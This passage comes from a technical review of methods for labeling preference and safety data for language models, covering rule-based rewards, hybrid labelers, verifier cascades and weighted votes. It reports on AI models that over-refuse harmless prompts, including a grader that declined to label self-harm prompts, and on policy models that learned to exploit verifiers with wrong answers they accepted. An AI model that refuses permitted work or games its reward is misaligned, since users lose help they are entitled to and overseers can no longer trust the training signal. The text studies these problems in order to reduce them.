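Of the last two rows, one shows almost no gain and the other shows a small loss. A builder can train the length-only classifier first, since it takes little compute, and consider a probe only if length predicts the labels well. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest a threshold of about 75 percent as a rule of thumb for their benchmarks.

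When a probe helps, the policy model can improve too. In the DPO experiment on LLMBar, labels from a simpler probe raised the smaller model's accuracy from 46.3 to 78.7 percent, close to the 82.5 percent achieved with human labels. On RewardBench 2, the improvement was only one to three points.

Probes need human labels from the same kind of data and access to the judge's activations, which rules out most hosted models. A probe shows that the activations can predict the human label, but it doesn't explain why the judge reached a different verdict. It is in effect a new model-based labeler, so the builder has to test it like any other.

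### What rules pass on

Nearly all of a rule's errors are systematic, because an unchanged rule labels every matching text the same way. If a rule marks the refusal as the better response whenever a prompt contains "kill", it mislabels every question about how to kill a process, and no correction for random noise will help. Rules also pass on their authors' assumptions about what a good response looks like. In the sycophancy experiment described earlier, the model trained on a fixed heuristic's labels agreed with users more often than the model trained on a judge's labels. If a verifier's conditions have a gap, a policy model can learn to exploit it and be rewarded for doing so.

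A builder can find the labels that a faulty rule may have affected more easily than those affected by a model judge's bias. Searching for "kill" returns every prompt that a rule matching that keyword could have mislabeled, but no similar search finds all the labels affected by a judge's preference for apologies.

Reading a rule doesn't always reveal its effects. The C4 blocklist doesn't mention dialect, and Dodge and colleagues found that it affects dialects unevenly only by running the filter and comparing groups of documents. The rule "choose the shorter answer" is also easy to understand, but only a test on labeled data shows that it works on LLMBar and is nearly useless on JudgeBench.

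Rules could have side effects like those in Kim and Choi's study, even though they contain no hidden preference for an animal. The students' preferences in that study shifted because the judges favored certain letters or larger numbers. A rule that rewarded the same features might shift a student's preferences in the same way, although Kim and Choi didn't test one. The builder could at least see which feature the rule rewarded, remove that feature and train again.

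## Having a model answer narrow questions while rules decide the label

A hybrid labeler can have a language model answer narrow questions, such as "Does the response refuse?", and then use fixed rules or weights to decide the label. For the Python question, the model might classify the prompt as an everyday topic, response A as an answer and response B as a refusal. A rule that ranks answers above refusals for harmless requests then selects A.

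Developers often call such systems "rule-based", although a model still reads every text and can misread it.

### Propositions, classes and weights

OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* developed this design because human labels had proved hard to control. In one experiment on replies to messages about self-harm, some annotators preferred those that gave a US hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. An earlier system, Sparrow, had also split good behavior into separate rules, but it needed more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations. OpenAI had a language model check the rules instead.

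Their method starts by deciding what kind of response each prompt should get. A "hard refusal" is a brief apology and a statement that the assistant can't help. A "soft refusal", for users who mention harming themselves, also acknowledges the user's feelings and encourages them to seek help. All other prompts should get an answer, which the researchers call "comply".

The policy is then divided into 21 propositions, true-or-false statements about a response such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user's request". A language model called the grader reads the prompt and response and gives a probability that each relevant proposition is true. Rules group the propositions into five classes: ideal, acceptable with flaws in style, unacceptable, illogical, and containing disallowed content. For example, a judgmental refusal is unacceptable even when refusing is correct.

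The propositions and classes feed into a reward for reinforcement learning. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, the total reward is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

$R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons. Each $\phi_i$ is the probability of one proposition or class, and $w_i$ is its weight.

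Suppose the reward model scores the apology in the Python example 1.2 and the command 1.0. The grader gives "refuses" a probability of 0.98 for the apology and 0.03 for the command, and the weight on that proposition is −2. The apology's total is $1.2 - 1.96 = -0.76$ and the command's is $1.0 - 0.06 = 0.94$, so the command now scores higher.

To choose the weights, the researchers had a model write four responses of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For each pair of responses to a prompt, they used the loss

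$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x, y_{\text{worse}}) - R_{\text{tot}}(x, y_{\text{better}})\big),$$

which is zero once the better response leads by at least 1. The Python pair, with a lead of 1.70, would add nothing to the loss. There are only about 20 weights for each response type, so fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. Anyone can read the weights, but the total reward also includes $R_{\text{rm}}$, which is as opaque as any other reward model.

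The first step used an automatic classifier to assign a response type to each training prompt, and an error there can make the rules reward the wrong response. People agreed with the classifier on 85 percent of the prompts it marked "comply". If it marked the Python question "hard refusal", the rules would reward the apology, even if the grader read both responses accurately.

### How well the grader answers

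The researchers labeled 518 responses by hand and used them to adjust the grader's prompts. They then tested four models of different sizes on the same responses. The smallest answered 43.8 percent of the questions correctly, the next two 68.1 and 74.8 percent, and the largest, comparable in size to GPT-4, 93.6 percent. Accuracy on new text could be lower, because they had tuned the prompts on these responses.

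The average also hides how poorly some of the models could judge responses. When asked whether a response contained disallowed content, the smallest model was right 7.4 percent of the time and the next smallest 92.5 percent. When asked whether a refusal included additional content, they were right 91.7 and 8.2 percent of the time, respectively. Each pair of figures adds up to about 100 percent, as would happen if the smallest model nearly always answered "yes" and the next smallest nearly always answered "no".

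If so, always answering "no" is about 92.5 percent accurate on disallowed content, and the largest model's 96.9 percent is only about 4.4 points better. The largest model was least accurate, at 82.9 percent, when judging whether a response fully complied with the request. This requires checking whether an answer is complete and accurate, which is much harder than finding an apology.

A weak grader causes ranking errors mostly on safe requests. On "comply" prompts, the total reward ranked a worse response above the ideal one in 32.7 percent of comparisons with the smallest grader and 1.5 percent with the largest. On prompts that called for a hard refusal, the rates were 5.2 and 0.3 percent. Policy models trained with larger graders also over-refused less, while their safety stayed about the same.

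### Rule-Based Rewards against human feedback

The main experiment compared three policy models. One learned only from helpfulness data, another also learned from human safety labels, and the third used Rule-Based Rewards. Members of the research team rated the responses without knowing which model wrote them. The combined score is the F1 score of the first two columns.

| Training | Free of unsafe content | Did not over-refuse | Combined score |
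|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Rule-Based Rewards scored 5.4 points higher than human feedback, but the model trained without safety data also scored 4.1 points higher than human feedback. The human-feedback model scored lower because it refused too many harmless prompts, including one about the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball. The sample also contained four times as many harmless prompts as prompts to refuse, which made it easier for a model without safety training to score well.

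The differences in safety were much clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. Llama Guard 2 rated 85.7 percent of the helpfulness-only model's responses safe, compared with 95.2 percent for Rule-Based Rewards and 98.8 percent for human feedback. Rule-Based Rewards were therefore slightly less safe than human feedback but avoided most of the over-refusal.

The human-feedback model's problems were partly due to how the researchers had collected its labels. The first version refused every harmless test prompt because annotators had seen too few refusals of such prompts, and so had rarely marked one down. The researchers repaired the data by inserting refusals from a list of about 50, then retrained the model. Better-designed human labels might have closed more of the gap. But the researchers had to find the problem after training and change thousands of comparisons, whereas a rule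 can be fixed by editing a proposition or refitting a few weights.

### Symbolic Preference Labeling

Symbolic Preference Labeling, the hybrid labeler that Lyu and Rahmani used to build preference pairs, has no learned weights. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, fills in ten attributes. Six describe the prompt:

- its topic, from a list of ten categories
- whether it mentions study or research
- whether it concerns a specific past event, era or person
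- whether it is for a work of fiction
- whether it asks for a specific method
- whether it asks for step-by-step instructions

The other four record whether the response refuses, gives substantive information, includes warnings, or points to professional help. The model fills in the prompt attributes once, without seeing any response, so they are the same for both responses in a pair.

Eight rules then assign each response one of five verdicts, ranked from 4 (best) to 0. The table shows six of the rules. "Framing" means the prompt mentions study, history or fiction, as defined above. A topic is "sensitive" if it falls into one of eight categories, such as violence or chemistry and biology.

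| Prompt | Response refuses | Response gives information |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday topic | unjustified refusal (1) | helpful compliance (4) |
| Sensitive topic, asks for a method or steps | justified refusal (3) | harmful compliance (0) |
| Sensitive topic with framing, no method or steps | unjustified refusal (1) | helpful compliance (4) |
| Sensitive topic, no framing, no method or steps | no rule | no rule |

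The seventh rule gives "partial compliance" (2) to any response that neither refuses nor provides information. The eighth counts most refusals about self-harm as justified if they point to professional help. The labeler marks the response with the higher verdict as preferred, and abstains if the verdicts tie or no rule covers one of the responses.

The Python question has an everyday topic, so the command gets a 4 and the apology a 1. But one wrong attribute reverses the label, as the keyword list did. If the model marks the topic as violence because of the word "kill", the command becomes harmful compliance (0) and the apology a justified refusal (3), since the prompt also asks for a specific method.

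### Checking the rules for contradictions

In a long list of refusal patterns, an exception can cancel a match that the exception's author never considered. Lyu and Rahmani ruled out contradictory verdicts with a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver showed that, for each of the 25 pairs of rules with different verdicts, no set of attributes would trigger both rules.

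Ten possible topics and nine yes-or-no attributes allow $10 \times 2^9 = 5{,}120$ combinations, few enough to test them all. No rule applies to 476 of them. Most of these have a topic outside the scheme, such as gambling, but 92 have a sensitive topic. "Is bleach poisonous?" probably falls among the 92, since it concerns chemistry but has no framing and asks for no method. The labeler would abstain whether the response answered or refused, although the right label is obvious.

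The solver can't detect a rule that is consistent but wrong. It also doesn't measure how often real prompts fall into the gaps, because some combinations are much more common than others.

### A recorded derivation

Lyu and Rahmani call the stored record behind each label a recorded derivation. It contains the attributes, the rules that applied, the verdicts and the ranking. They print the derivation for the first pair in their dataset, whose prompt asks for examples of boring and entertaining advertising by lawyers.

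| Recorded item | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | everyday | everyday |
| Historical framing | yes | yes |
| Asks for a method or steps | no | no |
| Refuses | no | yes |
| Gives substantive information | yes | no |
| Verdict | helpful compliance (4) | unjustified refusal (1) |

The first response wins. Someone who doubts the label can change an attribute and recompute it by hand. If the topic were "deception", the historical framing would start to matter, but the verdicts would stay the same. If the prompt also asked for a method, the verdicts would become harmful compliance and justified refusal, and the label would reverse. If the topic were "deception" and the prompt had neither the historical framing nor a request for a method, no rule would cover either response.

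The record can't show why the language model chose "everyday" or found historical framing in a question about advertising. Lyu and Rahmani also didn't test whether these records help people find more labeling errors.

### How accurate the attributes are

Lyu and Rahmani's check of 200 prompts uses the most common answer from six people as the reference for each prompt attribute. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the model and this reference, and Fleiss' kappa among the six people.

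| Attribute | Model against reference | Among the people | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.72 | 0.83 | – | – |
| Study or research | 0.48 | 0.30 | 36 | 1 |
| Historical framing | 0.71 | 0.71 | 6 | 0 |
| Fictional framing | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Specific method | 0.87 | 0.46 | 9 | 2 |
| Actionable steps | 0.46 | 0.45 | 43 | 0 |

The perfect score for fiction is based on only 12 positive examples. Nearly all the errors on the two weakest attributes are false positives. The model labeled 73 prompts as requesting step-by-step instructions, compared with 30 in the reference, and 64 as mentioning study or research, compared with 29 in the reference.

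These errors don't always change a label. The rules check whether the prompt requests a method or steps, so a wrong answer about steps has no effect if the model has correctly found a request for a method, or if the topic is an everyday one. On a sensitive topic with no request for a method, however, it makes the refusal the preferred response. A wrong answer about study or research can turn an abstention into a preference for answering. Lyu and Rahmani didn't measure how many final labels were wrong as a result of these errors.

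The people disagreed most on the study or research question, so the question itself may be part of the problem. Two of them used a form with one box for it, and the other four used a form with two. Nobody checked the response attributes against human labels.

For eight of the 200 prompts, the model produced no attributes and instead wrote a message declining to provide self-harm content and encouraging the user to seek help. All eight were among the 22 prompts marked in the dataset as harmful requests about self-harm. The model labeled all 19 harmless prompts on the subject without trouble. The failure rate was 4 percent overall but 36 percent among the harmful self-harm requests, where a correct label matters most.

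The labeler excluded these prompts instead of guessing. None of the prompts in the training set caused this failure, but in a larger dataset it could leave the policy model with few examples of how to respond to dangerous requests about self-harm. The OpenAI researchers had avoided a similar problem by using a grader without safety training, which identified disallowed content more precisely.

### Training on rule labels and judge labels

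In the judge comparison described earlier, Lyu and Rahmani trained the policy model, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, five times on each set of labels. The two sets agreed on 350 of the 443 pairs. The judge's prompt described each rule in one sentence, but the judge assigned a verdict to each response directly.

The table gives the refusal rates averaged over the five runs.

| | Rule labels | Judge labels | Difference (95% interval) |
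|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmless prompts (1,319) | 40.47% | 45.58% | −5.11 points (−5.53 to −4.69) |
| Refused toxic prompts (655) | 85.01% | 84.76% | +0.24 points (−0.10 to 0.59) |

The difference on harmless prompts is large compared with the variation between training runs. But the intervals cover only that variation, so a different set of pairs or another policy model could give a different result. The interval for toxic prompts includes zero, but that doesn't prove that the two sets of labels are equally safe.

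The researchers' selection of pairs doesn't obviously favor either labeler, but it prevents a general conclusion. They began with 9,060 responses and chose 481 of the pairs that the rules could label, using only prompts for which the judge could also supply a pair. They then dropped pairs that either labeler scored as a tie. In normal use, a judge would label its own selection of pairs, which might contain different prompts and harder comparisons.

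Using one Llama model for both labelers also makes their agreement hard to interpret. If the model misreads a prompt when filling in the attributes, it may make the same mistake when judging, so some of the 350 labels they agree on could be wrong. With a different judge, the number of disputed pairs might be much higher or lower.

The responses in the test were also cut off at 200 tokens. About 71 percent of the answers to harmless prompts reached that limit after training on the rule labels, and 66 percent after training on the judge's. A program searched the first 400 characters for refusal phrases, so it could still find most refusals. But nobody knows whether the other responses went on to give useful answers. On toxic prompts, a response that didn't refuse could have been harmful or offered a safe alternative.

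The rules preferred a justified refusal in 84 of the 443 pairs, while the judge did so in only 11. The judge's labels therefore rewarded answering more often, so it is puzzling that the model trained on them refused more harmless prompts. The paper doesn't explain this, though the preferred responses may also have differed in length or style. It also gives no refusal rates from before training, so it is unclear whether either set of labels reduced over-refusal or both increased it.

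The judge's verdicts do show one advantage of the rules, which is consistency within a pair. In 295 pairs, the judge called the answer helpful compliance and the refusal justified. The rules can't produce this combination, because they use the same prompt attributes for both responses and never count a refusal as justified when an answer would be helpful. The judge had the rules in its prompt but rated each response in a separate call, so it could read the same prompt in two ways. This inconsistency didn't reverse the labels, since helpful compliance ranks above a justified refusal, but it would matter to anyone who used the verdicts on their own.

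### Distinctions the attributes leave out

A policy model should answer the question "How do I safely dispose of leftover painkillers?" But under Lyu and Rahmani's definitions, the question concerns drugs, a sensitive topic, and asks for a method. The rules therefore label a useful answer as harmful compliance and a refusal as justified. The label would be wrong even if the language model filled in every attribute correctly.

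The topic attribute records the subject of a prompt and deliberately ignores whether the request is safe, and none of the other attributes records this either. Lyu and Rahmani acknowledge a related gap on the response side, where the rules can't distinguish harmful instructions from a safe alternative. Their solver can't supply the missing information because it uses the same ten attributes.

A builder could add an attribute such as "A full answer would help someone cause harm". That would fix the painkiller example, but the model would then be answering nearly the same question as an ordinary judge, so it would again be making the difficult decision. The design works best when the narrow questions are easier than the original one, as with "Does the response contain an apology?"

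More questions also mean more chances for error. If a label depends on five answers that are each right 93.6 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, all five are right for only about 72 percent of responses. Many labels would still be correct despite a wrong answer, as the lawyers' advertising example shows, so a builder has to measure the accuracy of the final labels separately.

### Learned weights and longer checklists

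Rules don't have to give each answer the same importance for every prompt. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, trained a reward model that first scores a response on ten readable concepts, such as correctness, safety and verbosity. It then combines the scores with weights that depend on the prompt:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\,c_k(x,y).$$

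Correctness might count more for a mathematics question, and safety more for a medical one. A reader can see the scores and weights for any response, but a neural network sets the weights, so no written rule explains why a prompt received them.

GPT-4o supplied the concept labels for training. Laguna and colleagues reduced the number needed by requesting those they expected to be most informative. The concept scores became accurate sooner than with randomly chosen labels, while accuracy on preferences stayed about the same. They didn't train a policy model with the resulting rewards. Some of the concepts, such as helpfulness, are nearly as broad as the preference they are meant to explain.

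*QA-LIGN* keeps the rules fixed and asks many more questions. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025), in *QA-LIGN*, had language models write 167 questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, grouped into 40 dimensions. Some are yes-or-no gates, and the rest ask for a letter grade. Failing a gate gives the whole dimension a score of −1. Otherwise the dimension gets its lowest grade, converted to a number. The reward is

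$$r = \min\left(s_{\text{harmless}},\; \frac{s_{\text{helpful}} + s_{\text{honest}} + s_{\text{harmless}}}{3}\right),$$

where each $s$ is the average score for one principle. A response that scores 0.9 for helpfulness, 0.9 for honesty and −0.6 for harmlessness averages 0.4, but its reward is −0.6. The formula doesn't let a helpful answer make up for a harmful one.

After 100 training steps, attacks on the QA-LIGN model succeeded on 18.7 percent of prompts across six safety tests. With DPO, they succeeded on 34.9 percent after the same number of steps and 18.4 percent after eight times as many. The QA-LIGN model also refused fewer harmless prompts. But QA-LIGN's steps take more compute than DPO's. By the paper's formula, QA-LIGN's settings require $167 \times 5 \times 16 = 13{,}360$ grader calls per step. The QA-LIGN model also learned to draft, criticize and revise its answers, so the results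 don't isolate the effect of the questions.

Dineen and colleagues argue that a policy model would struggle to exploit 167 checks at once. This is less convincing because one 8-billion-parameter model answers all of them, so a style that misleads it on one question may mislead it on many. The researchers chose an "uncensored" model because safety-trained models often refuse to grade harmful text. They also warn that harmful behavior may go unpenalized if no question covers it.

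### Rules about the order of events

Letting rules make the final decision makes the most sense when the label depends on a long sequence of events. For example, an AI agent that handles bills might have to follow the rule "If a valid invoice arrives, it must eventually be paid." The payment could come in the next step or hundreds of steps later.

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, write such rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. The invoice rule becomes

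$$\square\,(\text{invoice} \rightarrow \lozenge\,\text{paid}),$$

where $\square$ means "always" and $\lozenge$ means "eventually". A language model reads each step of the agent's log and records only whether an invoice arrived or a payment took place. A program keeps track of what the rule still requires. After an invoice it adds "eventually paid" to the remaining requirements, and after a payment it removes it.

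The program reports a rule as violated, satisfied or not yet decided. A payment rule is undecided when the log ends with an unpaid invoice, because the payment could still come later. Someone labeling finished logs for training would therefore have to add a deadline or count unfinished obligations as failures.

Alamdari and colleagues tested this method on logs from agents that delivered packages, cooked meals and ran science experiments in simulated environments. It found violations more accurately than judges that read the whole log, even when a small model did the labeling. Giving the judges the correct list of events for every step didn't reliably improve their accuracy, so their main difficulty was keeping track of the rule rather than recognizing what had happened.

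A second experiment used artificial logs to test this directly. Smaller models began to fail when two relevant events were about ten steps apart. Leading models handled a simple rule well over much longer gaps but did worse when the rule was complex. The models named in the study date from 2024 and 2025, so newer judges may do better.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that the program's "violated" and "satisfied" verdicts are always correct if the model labels every event correctly, so a wrong verdict can only come from the model misreading the log. Accuracy on individual events was between 0.87 and 0.99 in two of the environments but only 0.77 to 0.79 in the package-delivery one, where the largest models did no better than the smallest.

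### When the policy calls for judgment

All these systems need a policy that someone can break into questions in advance. OpenAI's public policy for how its own models should behave now leaves more to judgment. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduced the new version in October 2026, says that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

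According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the update removes much of the detailed style guidance and adds a section on using context to understand what people want. The propositions in Rule-Based Rewards included several points of style, such as whether a refusal has a short apology and adds nothing else. Such a checklist is easy to grade but can reward the same short refusal in situations that call for different responses.

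The change may be smaller than it sounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He also criticized many of the new examples, saying their answers are too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A labeler's test cases can have the same problem, since obvious refusals and obvious answers won't show whether the labeler's questions can handle the painkiller example.

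The Model Spec describes how models should behave, not how OpenAI labels its training data, so it doesn't show that the company has stopped labeling with rules. It also keeps firm safety boundaries, which are the easiest part of a policy to turn into narrow questions. For requests that depend on context, a hybrid labeler can abstain when no rule applies. But if the builder drops the pairs it abstains on, the policy model gets no examples of the judgment the policy requires.

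## Running rules and models in sequence or by vote

Rule-Based Rewards and similar hybrids split one labeling decision between a model and a set of rules. A builder who already has a working rule and a working model can instead keep both unchanged and combine their labels. In a sequence, also called a cascade, one labeler labels some items and passes the rest to the other. In a vote, all the labelers label the same items and a formula combines the results.

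### Which items the model should see

Rules take almost no compute, so they normally run first. If a rule's flags are nearly always right, the model only needs to check the unflagged items. If the rule catches nearly every item it should but also flags many it shouldn't, the model only needs to check the flagged items.

Quan and colleagues' comparison of a 31-phrase refusal list with GPT-4o on 200 responses shows how much the order of the labelers matters. The published totals don't show which errors the two labelers shared, but they limit what each sequence could have achieved.

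| | Calls to GPT-4o | Refusals missed (of 94) | False alarms (of 106) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list alone | 0 | 41 | 4 |
| GPT-4o alone | 200 | 10 | 2 |
| GPT-4o checks unflagged responses | 143 | 0 to 10 | 4 to 6 |
| GPT-4o checks flagged responses | 57 | 41 to 51 | 0 to 2 |

Checking only the flagged responses takes the fewest calls, but it can't recover the 41 refusals that the list missed. Likewise, if a judge checks only the questions flagged by a list of violent words, it can clear the Python question but never receives "How do I get rid of my neighbor for good?"

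### A blocklist followed by a classifier

*Deep Ignorance* filters training data to keep a language model from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. A blocklist flags documents, and a model checks only those. To build the blocklist, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on the subject and then confirm that each term was relevant. Further selection left 6,178 terms.

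About 91.6 percent of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A small classifier, fine-tuned on 198,184 labeled documents, could then classify the other 8.4 percent. Building this filter and running it on the whole training set took 0.83 percent as much compute as training the model.

On test documents that were mostly scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, the blocklist had 98 percent recall and 58 percent precision. Adding web pages lowered precision to 44 percent and left recall almost unchanged. But the researchers took those web pages only from ones the blocklist had already flagged, so the test could not include relevant web pages that the list had missed, and its recall on ordinary web text is unknown.

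The blocklist's precision on web text also seems to be much lower than 44 percent, since Llama labeled only about 11 percent of roughly 75,000 flagged web pages as relevant. Most of what the blocklist sent to the classifier was therefore harmless, which is acceptable for a first stage meant to over-flag.

The classifier's threshold determines how many of these wrongly flagged documents are still removed. The researchers set it low, removing a document if any part of it had more than about a 1 percent probability of being relevant. In the last stage of training, which used more scientific text, this removed 5.0 percent of documents, compared with 9.4 percent for the blocklist alone. A threshold of 50 percent would have removed only 0.94 percent of the pretraining documents, or about 11 percent of those flagged, which is close to the share that Llama had judged relevant.

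The table compares models trained with each filter. The first score is the average of two tests of the unwanted knowledge. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 25 percent.

| Filter | Unwanted knowledge | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist alone | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, then classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% |

Both filters removed about the same amount of unwanted knowledge. The model trained on classifier-filtered data did slightly better on general knowledge, but it also scored higher than the model trained on unfiltered data, so some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs. Deleting every flagged document was simpler and worked almost as well, probably because web text is plentiful. This would be riskier in a small preference dataset, where the false alarms might include most of the examples on a topic.

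### Rules first for mathematical answers

The most complete test of sending unflagged items to a model comes from research on verifiers for mathematical answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based verifiers on answers to questions from four datasets. GPT-4o supplied the reference labels, which agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 1,000 answers (Cohen's kappa of 0.93).

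When the rules accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99 percent of the time on average. But they rejected many correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 45° where the answer key had π/4. The simplest verifier, which mainly compares text strings, had an average recall of 86 percent. A Hugging Face verifier that can also interpret mathematical notation reached 93 percent.

Recall was lower for answers from stronger models, which can solve harder questions whose answers are more difficult to match. It was much lower outside mathematics, with the three verifiers recognizing only 35 to 58 percent of correct answers on general science questions.

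The researchers then had a small reasoning model, with 1.5 billion parameters, check every answer that the Hugging Face rules rejected. On one dataset, the rules accepted 95.1 percent of the correct answers, and the model accepted 51 percent of the correct answers that the rules had rejected. The recall of the sequence was therefore

$$0.951 + 0.049 \times 0.51 \approx 0.976.$$

Averaged over the four datasets, recall rose by about three points and precision fell slightly.

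| Verifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 99.5% | 92.9% |
| Model alone | 97.5% | 76.1% |
| Rules, then model | 98.0% | 95.7% |

The model had poor recall on its own because small models sometimes overthink easy cases. In the sequence, the rules accepted most of those cases before they reached the model.

The sequence also improved results in training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning with the sequence averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for one trained with the rules alone, though training took 25.7 percent longer. Sequences with a different second-stage model also scored higher than rules on a harder mathematics dataset (60.6 against 58.7) and on science questions (45.0 against 41.4). These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so the size of each difference is uncertain, but the sequence scored higher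 in all three comparisons.

A better score on a fixed set of answers didn't guarantee better training. Some verifiers fine-tuned for the task beat general models on the fixed set, but the policy model later learned to produce wrong answers that these verifiers accepted. Huang, Zeng and colleagues detected this by having GPT-4o regrade samples throughout training. The verifier's rewards kept rising while the rewards based on GPT-4o's grades fell. A verifier that gave its verdict without writing out its reasoning showed no such gap in their training run.

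### When adding a model makes the labels worse

The model rechecks every wrong answer that the rules correctly reject. If it accepts too many of them, the sequence can be worse than the rules alone, even though its recall is higher.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe a measure that captures this trade-off. Let $f$ be the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. If the errors are random, the strength of the learning signal is roughly proportional to

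$$J = 1 - f - m.$$

In one study, a rule-based verifier rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so $J = 0.896$. A language model rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones, so $J = 0.502$. Suppose the model checks everything the rules reject, and the two make independent errors on correct answers. Only $0.104 \times 0.162$, or 1.7 percent, of correct answers would then fail both checks. However, the sequence would accept every wrong answer the model accepts, so $J$ would be $1 - 0.336 - 0.017 = 0.647$. Recall would rise from 89.6 to 98.3 percent, but the learning signal would fall by more than a quarter.

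With these rules, the model could recover at most 8.7 percent of the correct answers ($0.104 \times 0.838$). Adding the model would therefore strengthen the signal only if it accepted fewer than 8.7 percent of the wrong answers. A builder can measure both rates on a sample of the answers that the rules reject.

$J$ doesn't account for errors that the policy model can learn to cause. Gupta and Joshi conclude that even false positives that are rare at first can make training collapse if the policy model can trigger them at will.

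### More complex answers

The rules' high precision also depends on the answers being fairly simple. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, studied questions whose answers are matrices, sets, equations and similar objects. Two people judged cases where the rule-based Hugging Face verifier and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed about whether an answer was correct. In the 168 cases where the two people agreed, o3 was right 94 percent of the time and the rules 6 percent. The sample left out every case where the rules and o3 agreed, so the 6 percent is not the rules' overall accuracy.

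The direction of the errors is more worrying for a sequence. According to the published precision and recall, the rules accepted 93 of the 168 answers, and people judged 88 of those to be wrong. A sequence that accepts whatever the rules accept would never pass those 88 answers to the model. The researchers sampled equal numbers of disagreements in both directions, so the figures don't show how common these errors are. But a builder with complex answers can't assume a precision of 99 percent.

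Aggarwal and colleagues also used each of three verifiers alone to train a 4-billion-parameter model. The table gives the average score on mathematics and science benchmarks. Before training, the model scored 13.3.

| Verifier used in training | Trained on simpler answers | Trained on complex answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| Small fine-tuned verifier | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| Large general model (GPT-OSS-120B) | 30.5 | 31.8 |

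The choice of verifier hardly mattered for simpler answers. For complex ones, training with the fine-tuned verifier made the model worse, although the verifier had agreed with people on 83 percent of the 168 disputed cases. The same verifier had worked well as the second stage in the sequences of Huang, Zeng and colleagues, where rules ran first and most answers were simpler. Neither study shows which of these differences explains the better result.

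### Sequences for safety labels

Mathematical rules are so precise because they can check answers against an answer key. Safety labels have no answer key, so the precision and recall figures don't apply to them, though the reasoning about order still does.

For refusal tags, the rule's label should usually be final for the responses it flags, because an explicit phrase such as "I can't help with that" is strong evidence of a refusal. A model judge can then check the remaining responses for indirect refusals. The rule can wrongly flag responses that quote or negate a refusal, so a builder who expects many of these should have the judge check the flagged responses too.

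Harm is harder to label with rules and models in sequence. Word lists flag many harmless texts. A model can filter these out, but checking only the flagged texts works only if the list misses very little. A list may meet that condition for papers on dangerous biology, which can hardly avoid technical terms. It is a poor first stage for finding threats or sarcastic insults, because they don't need any particular word.

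The rule and the model need to follow the same guideline, or the dataset can mix two definitions of the same label. This may have happened with the patterns and judges that labeled reasoning as "faithful".

A policy model is likely to exploit a labeler mainly when the labeler scores new responses during training. In DPO on a fixed set of pairs, the policy model can still absorb the labeler's biases, but it gets no feedback on new responses that the labeler would wrongly reward.

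### Weighting each vote

A builder with several labelers can also let them vote. Weak supervision means training on labels from many cheap, error-prone sources instead of labels assigned by hand. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) built *Snorkel*, a widely used system for it. Users write "labeling functions", each of which labels an item or abstains. A function can be a keyword rule, an existing classifier or a database lookup, and a judge's verdict can also serve as one.

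A simple majority vote gives a poor labeler as much say as a good one. Suppose there are two possible labels, $+1$ and $-1$, and labeler $j$ is right with probability $a_j$. Its vote $v_j$ is $+1$, $-1$, or 0 if it abstains. If both labels are equally likely beforehand and the labelers make independent errors, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log \frac{P(+1 \mid \text{votes})}{P(-1 \mid \text{votes})} = \sum_j v_j \log \frac{a_j}{1-a_j}.$$

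Each labeler's weight is the logarithm of its odds of being right. A labeler that is right half the time has odds of 1 and a weight of zero, so its vote has no effect.

Suppose two rules prefer the apology in the Python pair and a judge prefers the command. Each rule is right on 75 percent of pairs, or odds of 3 to 1, and the judge is right on 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1. Adding the logarithms of the odds is the same as multiplying the odds, so the two rules together have odds of $3 \times 3 = 9$ to 1, equal to the judge's. The combined label therefore gives each response a probability of 50 percent, whereas a majority vote would have chosen the apology.

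But both rules probably prefer the apology because they match the word "kill". If they share keywords and always make the same mistakes, the second rule adds no information. The odds are then 9 to 3 in favor of the command, a probability of 75 percent.

Judges can share errors too. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judge models carry about as much information as two independent votes. If nine judges were each 90 percent accurate and independent, the odds that a unanimous verdict was correct would be $9^9$, or about 387 million to 1. With two agreeing votes, the odds would be only 81 to 1. Treating the nine judges as independent would therefore greatly overstate the labels' certainty.

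### Estimating accuracy from agreement

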